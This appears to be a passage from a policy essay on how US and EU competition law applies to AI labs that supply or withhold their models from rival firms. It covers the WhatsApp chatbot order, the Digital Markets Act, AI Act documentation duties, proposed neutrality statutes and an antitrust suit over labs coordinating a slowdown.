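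### Refusing a rival in Europe

EU law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network, and the competitor refused. The EU's Court of Justice said that such a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asked, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable to that firm's business. The delivery network wasn't indispensable, because the publisher could use the post or sell through shops. To show that it couldn't set up its own network, the publisher would have had to prove that a second network was uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as its competitor's, not just for a small one.

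The Court relaxed this test in February 2025. Google had refused to let the energy company Enel's app for finding and booking electric-car charging points run on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Clifford Chance (2025) notes that Google Maps didn't offer these functions at the time but could have added them later. The Court ruled that a platform need not be indispensable if its dominant owner developed it "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. Google could still refuse an app that would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible to support. Otherwise it had to do the necessary work within a reasonable time, and could charge for it.

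*Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine* argues that courts shouldn't extend the ruling beyond digital platforms, and that it's unclear how they should decide whether a company developed a platform for others to use. A lab's API looks like an easy case, because it exists to let other firms' software use the model.

The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which imposes fixed duties on large platforms without anyone having to prove an abuse. It applies only to companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only to their listed services. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counted seven gatekeepers in April, including Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and 23 services, such as Google Search, Android and WhatsApp. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the list, and none of the services was a model API.

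The European Commission's first review of the Digital Markets Act concluded that the Act didn't need revising, but named AI as an area for closer attention. Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the Commission will apply the Act to AI built into a designated service, or to AI that fits an existing category such as virtual assistants. ICLE points out that a new AI company whose product fits none of the categories stays outside the Act however large it becomes. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that the Act's bans on self-preferencing and discriminatory access would suit AI models well, but acknowledges that the Commission decided against extending the Act to generative AI.

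So far, the Act has done more to help AI companies reach users than to help firms get models. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that the Commission issued an order on WhatsApp in June and, about a month later, set binding requirements for how Google treats competing AI assistants on Android.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The WhatsApp case is the closest test so far of how European law treats a company that opens an API and then closes it. According to Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia through WhatsApp until January 2026 (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The assistants used an API that Meta offers to businesses. On 15 October 2025, Meta announced terms that banned general-purpose assistants from the API, which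 left Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let competitors back in for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee shut them out as effectively as the ban had. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta's conduct was at first sight a refusal to give other companies access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for them and previously opened to them.

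The temporary order lasts until the Commission decides the main case or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, subsidised by the European businesses that do pay (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint is reasonable for OpenAI, but smaller assistants would have faced the same fee.

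Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission has since published the full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that competitors didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee restored real access. The appeal and the main investigation are unresolved.

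This is only the second order of its kind under the current rules, after one against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. Meta has some reason for hope. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* notes that in 2001 the court suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health within months, and the Commission later withdrew it. Steptoe also expects the main case to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to the competing assistants. It seems doubtful that the case will depend on this after Android Auto, because Meta had opened the API to outside businesses, and Steptoe itself says that withdrawing access is easier to challenge than refusing it from the start.

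### A lab that never sold access, and one that stopped

Suppose one lab has only ever used its model in its own products, while another sold API access for three years and then stopped supplying its competitors.

| Law | Lab that never sold access | Lab that sold access and stopped |
|---|---|---|
| US monopoly law | Almost certainly free to refuse | At risk only if it has monopoly power and gave up profitable sales to weaken a competitor |
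| EU law on dominant companies | Free to refuse unless it is dominant, its model is indispensable and the refusal would eliminate competition | At risk if it is dominant, even if its model isn't indispensable, unless it can justify stopping |
| Digital Markets Act | No general duty to supply a model | No general duty to supply a model |

The first lab faces the least legal risk while other labs sell models of similar quality. If it were the only lab with AI that could do most mental work, a European court might find the model indispensable, because a competitor couldn't buy a substitute or afford to build one. American law would probably still let the lab refuse to supply it, because there would be no earlier sales to suggest that the lab was giving up profit by refusing.

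Windsurf resembles the second lab's customers. It said it had offered to pay for full capacity when Anthropic cut it off, much as Highlands had offered the full price for lift tickets. Under Android Auto, Windsurf could have argued that Anthropic built the API for firms like Windsurf. But it would probably have lost in both the US and the EU, because it could buy good models elsewhere and Anthropic was unlikely to count as dominant. Anthropic could also have argued that it was refusing to supply a company that OpenAI was about to own.

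It is harder to say how the law applies to a lab that sells older models but withholds its newest one. The lab has already opened its platform to others if the relevant platform is the API, but has never done so if the platform is the new model. No court has settled this question, which matters more than either simple case because Anthropic handled Mythos this way.

US and EU law also differ on dominant firms that supply competitors but give them worse service. In the US, Verizon won *Trinko* even though the complaint was about bad service rather than an outright refusal. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the EU's court held that a customer who gets access on unfair terms doesn't have to prove that the access is indispensable. A dominant lab that deliberately slowed its competitors' requests would therefore run a greater legal risk in Europe, if someone could prove it had done so.

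As a side effect of these rules, a lab that expects to compete with its customers one day takes less legal risk if it never opens an API. The revenue from an API is usually worth that risk, but a lab far ahead of its rivals might decide it isn't.

### What the AI Act makes labs tell their customers

The EU's AI Act doesn't require labs to supply their models to other firms, but under Article 53 the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to any firm that intends to build the model into its own AI system. The documentation must enable the firm to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet its own legal duties. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the technical means of integration, the size and format of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The lab can protect trade secrets. Most open-source models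 are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

A firm that sells contract-review software could use this information to learn how long a document the model can handle. It couldn't use the Act to demand a newer model or the same speed as the lab's own legal product. A lab that uses its model only in its own products has no downstream firms to inform, though it still has the Act's other duties as a model provider when it puts those products on the European market.

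A firm that changes a model can take on some of the lab's duties. A firm that only writes instructions and retrieves documents remains the provider of its own system. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original took $1 billion worth of computing, the firm would have to spend more than about $330 million at the same prices, so ordinary fine-tuning falls far short. A firm above the threshold has to document only its own changes to the model.

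Labs often don't disclose how much computation they used to train a model. If the model poses systemic risk and a firm modifying it can't find out that figure, the firm must instead use a third of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3 × 10²⁴. This is much less than a third of the computation used to train the largest models, so a customer can take on duties it would have avoided if the lab had disclosed the figure.

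The Act assigns duties for risky uses separately, regardless of computing power. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, even if it hasn't changed the model's weights. The firm that supplied the chatbot must cooperate and provide the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. This division is sensible because the company that chose to screen applicants knows much more about how the tool will affect them.

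### The Vanderbilt neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan want a law that applies before anyone has proved market dominance. Their paper, which Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator published in January 2026, includes a sample statute for the US Congress. They borrow its main rule from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed telephone companies. A model provider couldn't discriminate unjustly or unreasonably between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability, usage limits or access to model versions. The provider's own products would count as customers, as would companies it invests in or partners with.

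The statute would also forbid some practices outright. A lab couldn't give its own products or partners priority when computing power is scarce. It couldn't charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once. It also couldn't use a customer's private business information to compete with that customer, which would give legal force to the assurances labs offer when they send engineers into banks and manufacturers. Labs would also have to publish their prices, discounts, service policies and reasons for denying service.

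A lab could still sell faster service at a higher price if the difference was reasonable. It could also turn away companies controlled by a foreign adversary, a term the statute takes from the 2024 law on TikTok. That law counts a company as controlled if owners from a country such as China hold at least 20% of it. A Singapore software firm with a 40% Chinese owner can use Claude under Anthropic's current ownership rule, but the statute would not protect the firm if Anthropic tightened that rule.

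Some of the wording needs fixing. The exceptions list things that nothing in the section requires a lab to do, and the last is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses labs from stopping misuse, though the exception is clearly meant to leave them free to stop it. The ban on bundles is also very broad. It covers any product not required to provide the model, so it might stop Google from selling Gemini with office software, even if customers liked the combination and no competitor was harmed.

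Ramzanali and Rajan say that under their rule Anthropic couldn't have cut Windsurf off. The statute makes that outcome likely but not certain. Anthropic sells access to its models, so the rule would bind it. Cursor was a similar customer and kept its access, but only Windsurf was about to be bought by OpenAI. The statute doesn't specify whether a customer about to join a rival lab is still similarly situated to one that isn't.

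Anthropic's other reason, a shortage of computing capacity, would have received closer scrutiny. Taking capacity from Windsurf to reserve it for Claude Code would have broken the ban on favouring a lab's own products. Favouring Cursor wouldn't have broken that ban unless Anthropic had a stake in Cursor or a partnership with it, though the general rule against unreasonable discrimination would still have applied. Anthropic might also have argued that it was protecting Claude from copying by a competitor. A court could reasonably have answered that Anthropic should have waited until OpenAI owned Windsurf.

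Even a good legal case might have come too late for Windsurf, which had five days' notice. The statute sets no minimum notice period and leaves Congress to work out enforcement. A rule requiring labs to give customers six months' notice before cutting them off, except in an emergency, would have helped Windsurf more than a lawsuit it might have won two years later.

### Escaping the rule by having no API

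The proposal's main weakness is that a lab might avoid it by not supplying other firms. Ramzanali and Rajan describe a rule for providers that offer an API to outsiders, so a lab that sold only its own chatbot would have no API customers to treat unequally.

The sample statute is less clear about whether a lab must supply other firms. It covers anyone who uses communications "to offer a foundation model", and defines such a model as a component of an information system. A court might decide that a company offering ChatGPT also offers the model inside it. The statute also bans undue preference for "any particular person", which isn't limited to customers. A start-up could argue that a lab gives its own product an undue preference by refusing everyone else. But that would stretch a rule about equal treatment into a duty to start selling, and *Trinko* suggests that American judges would be reluctant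 to go that far without clearer words from Congress.

Whether a lab would close its API depends on the size of its lead. In the earlier example of ten markets, the lab with a wide lead earned the most, $1,140 million a year, by building products in six markets and selling access only in the other four. The neutrality rule would forbid that, because the lab would be supplying its own six products while refusing their competitors. The lab would have to sell access in all ten markets or close its API.

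| Choice under a neutrality rule | Yearly earnings with a wide lead | Yearly earnings with a narrow lead |
|---|---|---|
| Supply all ten firms | $600m | $240m |
| Supply no one and sell six products | $900m | $180m |

The first row assumes that the lab's own products only break even once competitors have the same model. The lab keeps selling if its lead is narrow, as the rule intends, but if its lead is wide, it closes its API unless each of its six products could still make at least $50 million a year against competitors that have the same model. The rule could therefore cut off other firms' access when one lab is far ahead, which is when they need it most.

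No large lab is likely to do this soon. Anthropic depends on metered use for most of its revenue, and its lead over OpenAI and Google is short. But the law would also cover later models, and Congress could close the gap by requiring any lab above a certain size to supply its model on reasonable terms. That would be a far bigger step than requiring neutrality, because a regulator would have to judge whether prices were fair as well as equal.

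A lab could also avoid part of the rule while keeping its API. Anthropic's code-scanning service gives customers results from Mythos without selling them the model. The statute requires labs to offer access to model versions fairly, so a competing scanner company would have a good argument for getting Mythos too. Anthropic would answer that a model able to attack computer systems is safer inside a product it controls.

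### Besanson's four rules

Besanson would regulate fewer companies, in more detail. A lab would have duties only if many firms depended on its model, it competed with its customers in several kinds of product, customers found it hard to leave, and someone had shown that it discriminated. Its duties would then be these:

| Rule | What the lab would have to do |
|---|---|
| Equal service | Give similar API customers service about as good as its own products get, and publish figures on speed, errors and usage limits |
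| Open routing | Keep records of why its assistant chose one tool or service over another, including any commercial tie |
| Fair terms | Offer reasonable, non-discriminatory terms, and not punish customers for using other labs |
| Open tiers | Explain in advance why it restricts a model, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the technical conditions for wider release |

A restriction that meets all the conditions in the last row would be presumed legitimate. Besanson judged that Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview met them in April 2026, subject to a fresh review at each release. Anthropic's later pause on general releases would be harder to approve if the company offered new models to selected customers during the pause, because it has promised to resume only when it is satisfied with its filters. The rule would require Anthropic to publish what those filters must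 achieve.

Besanson's trigger for tiered access applies when the gap in ability multiplied by the share of customers excluded is above 0.2, unless the lab is transparent enough. Besanson estimates this figure at 0.24 to 0.38 for Mythos Preview. The trigger for worse service is a measured gap in quality above 0.1. But a regulator would need good measurements to designate a lab, and the lab wouldn't have to publish the relevant figures until it was designated. A short disclosure duty for every large lab, like the one in the Vanderbilt statute, would solve this.

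A lab could satisfy the equal-service rule by making its own product worse, which might be cheaper than improving service for competitors. Like the Vanderbilt rule, Besanson's rules wouldn't apply to a lab with no API, because no outside firm would depend on the lab.

### Separating models from applications

A government could instead forbid a company to own both a frontier model and the applications that run on it. OpenAI would have to sell off ChatGPT, and Anthropic would have to sell off Claude Code. American law has imposed similar splits before. From 1906, railways generally couldn't carry goods they had produced, and in 1984 AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies.

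Separation would remove most of a lab's motive to favour its own product. It would also close the gap in the neutrality rules, since a lab that couldn't sell applications would have to supply other firms to earn revenue. But the lab could still sign an exclusive deal with one legal software company or keep its best model for its own research, so the government would also need some neutrality rule.

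Besanson accepts separation only as a last resort, because it would destroy the savings from developing a model and a product together. The earlier results from Xu and colleagues suggest that a law splitting every lab would hurt users in markets where a company learns a lot from staying with one model, and help them where it learns little.

Regulators would also find it difficult to draw the line between a model and an application. A basic chat window does little more than pass text to a model, but ChatGPT also searches the web, remembers past conversations and runs programs. Labs train their models to work with particular tools, so a regulator would have to decide whether those tools belonged to the model or the application.

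A milder version would leave the lab in one piece but make its product teams buy the model through the same API, on the same terms, as everyone else. Britain did this with BT's telephone network in 2006, when it required BT's new network division, Openreach, to offer competitors the same products and processes BT used itself. If Claude Code had to use Anthropic's public API, Anthropic couldn't slow the API down without slowing Claude Code too. This looks much more promising than a full split, although the lab would lose some improvements that depend on close access to the model.

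### Investment, pretexts and enforcement

The Supreme Court's concern in *Trinko* about investment also applies to labs. A lab that must share its best model with competitors may spend less on building the next one. For this reason, Besanson recommends tolerating a small gap in service, perhaps 0.10 to 0.15, though that range is a judgement and not a result of the model. Rules on openness can also discourage investment, as the "openness trap" showed.

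Neutrality discourages investment less than one might expect, because it doesn't cap prices. A lab with a much better model could still charge much more for it. But a high price hurts competitors more than it hurts the lab, which pays itself. Suppose a lab sells a coding plan for $100 a month, and a typical customer's usage would cost $90 at the public API price. A competitor that pays the API price, has $20 in other costs and also charges $100 loses $10 on a typical customer. If serving that usage costs the lab only $30 and its other costs are the same, it makes $50, even though it formally charges itself the same API price.

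EU law can treat a margin squeeze by a dominant company as an abuse. In 2009, the US Supreme Court rejected such claims against companies that have no duty to supply their rivals. A neutrality law would therefore need a test of whether the lab's own product could make a profit if the lab had to pay the API price.

Under a narrow safety exception, a lab may have to give a dangerous model to a customer it doesn't trust, but under a broad one it can call any inconvenient competitor a risk. Besanson's requirement to publish reasons in advance would help, because a lab would find it harder to invent a safety concern after a customer became a competitor. A regulator could also check whether the lab applies the same limits to its own products. Where it doesn't, as with Anthropic's scanner, the lab should have to show why its own controls justify the difference, and let a competitor with equally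 good controls qualify for the same treatment.

The strongest practical objection is that enforcement is slow. Besanson estimates that ordinary antitrust cases take five to ten years. Ramzanali and Rajan agree that these cases are slow, and doubt that voluntary promises by the labs would work. They expect a Federal Trade Commission rule to end up in court, so they prefer an act of Congress. Even the EU's emergency order on WhatsApp came 187 days after the investigation opened. By comparison, 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, customers could buy a rival to its exploit-writing ability.

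Regulators can make up for some of that delay by requiring evidence in advance. If labs had to publish their response times, and independent testers checked them, a start-up could support its complaint with data. But a cut-off with five days' notice is much easier to prove than a small difference in speed, so notice periods and quick temporary orders would probably achieve more at first than detailed rules on service.

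### When labs agree with one another

American law is far stricter when competitors act together. One lab can usually stop selling its best model without breaking antitrust law. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to stop selling theirs, a court could find the agreement illegal even if none of them was a monopolist. But each lab could adopt the same restriction for its own reasons, and matching behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement.

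A lawsuit over slowing down AI development may test where that line falls. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging labs to cooperate on a slower pace, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that will make subscriptions less valuable. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December.

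The plaintiffs have to show that the four executives made a commitment to one another rather than merely expressing similar opinions. Public support for a general idea is weak evidence of a commitment, especially if each lab went on setting its own schedule. They also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult when nobody knows what the labs would otherwise have released.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition was the danger, and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. The labs could try to argue that an agreement on safety tests leaves them free to compete, unlike an agreement to delay better products.

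Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman thought the labs could begin without one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. As the headline indicates, the Trump administration suspected them of trying to keep out competitors.

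Anthropic avoided most of this risk by acting alone when it paused its general releases in November. Amodei's hope that competitors will do the same doesn't make the pause an agreement, but private promises from them to do so might. A law that set the same release conditions for every lab would make such promises unnecessary.
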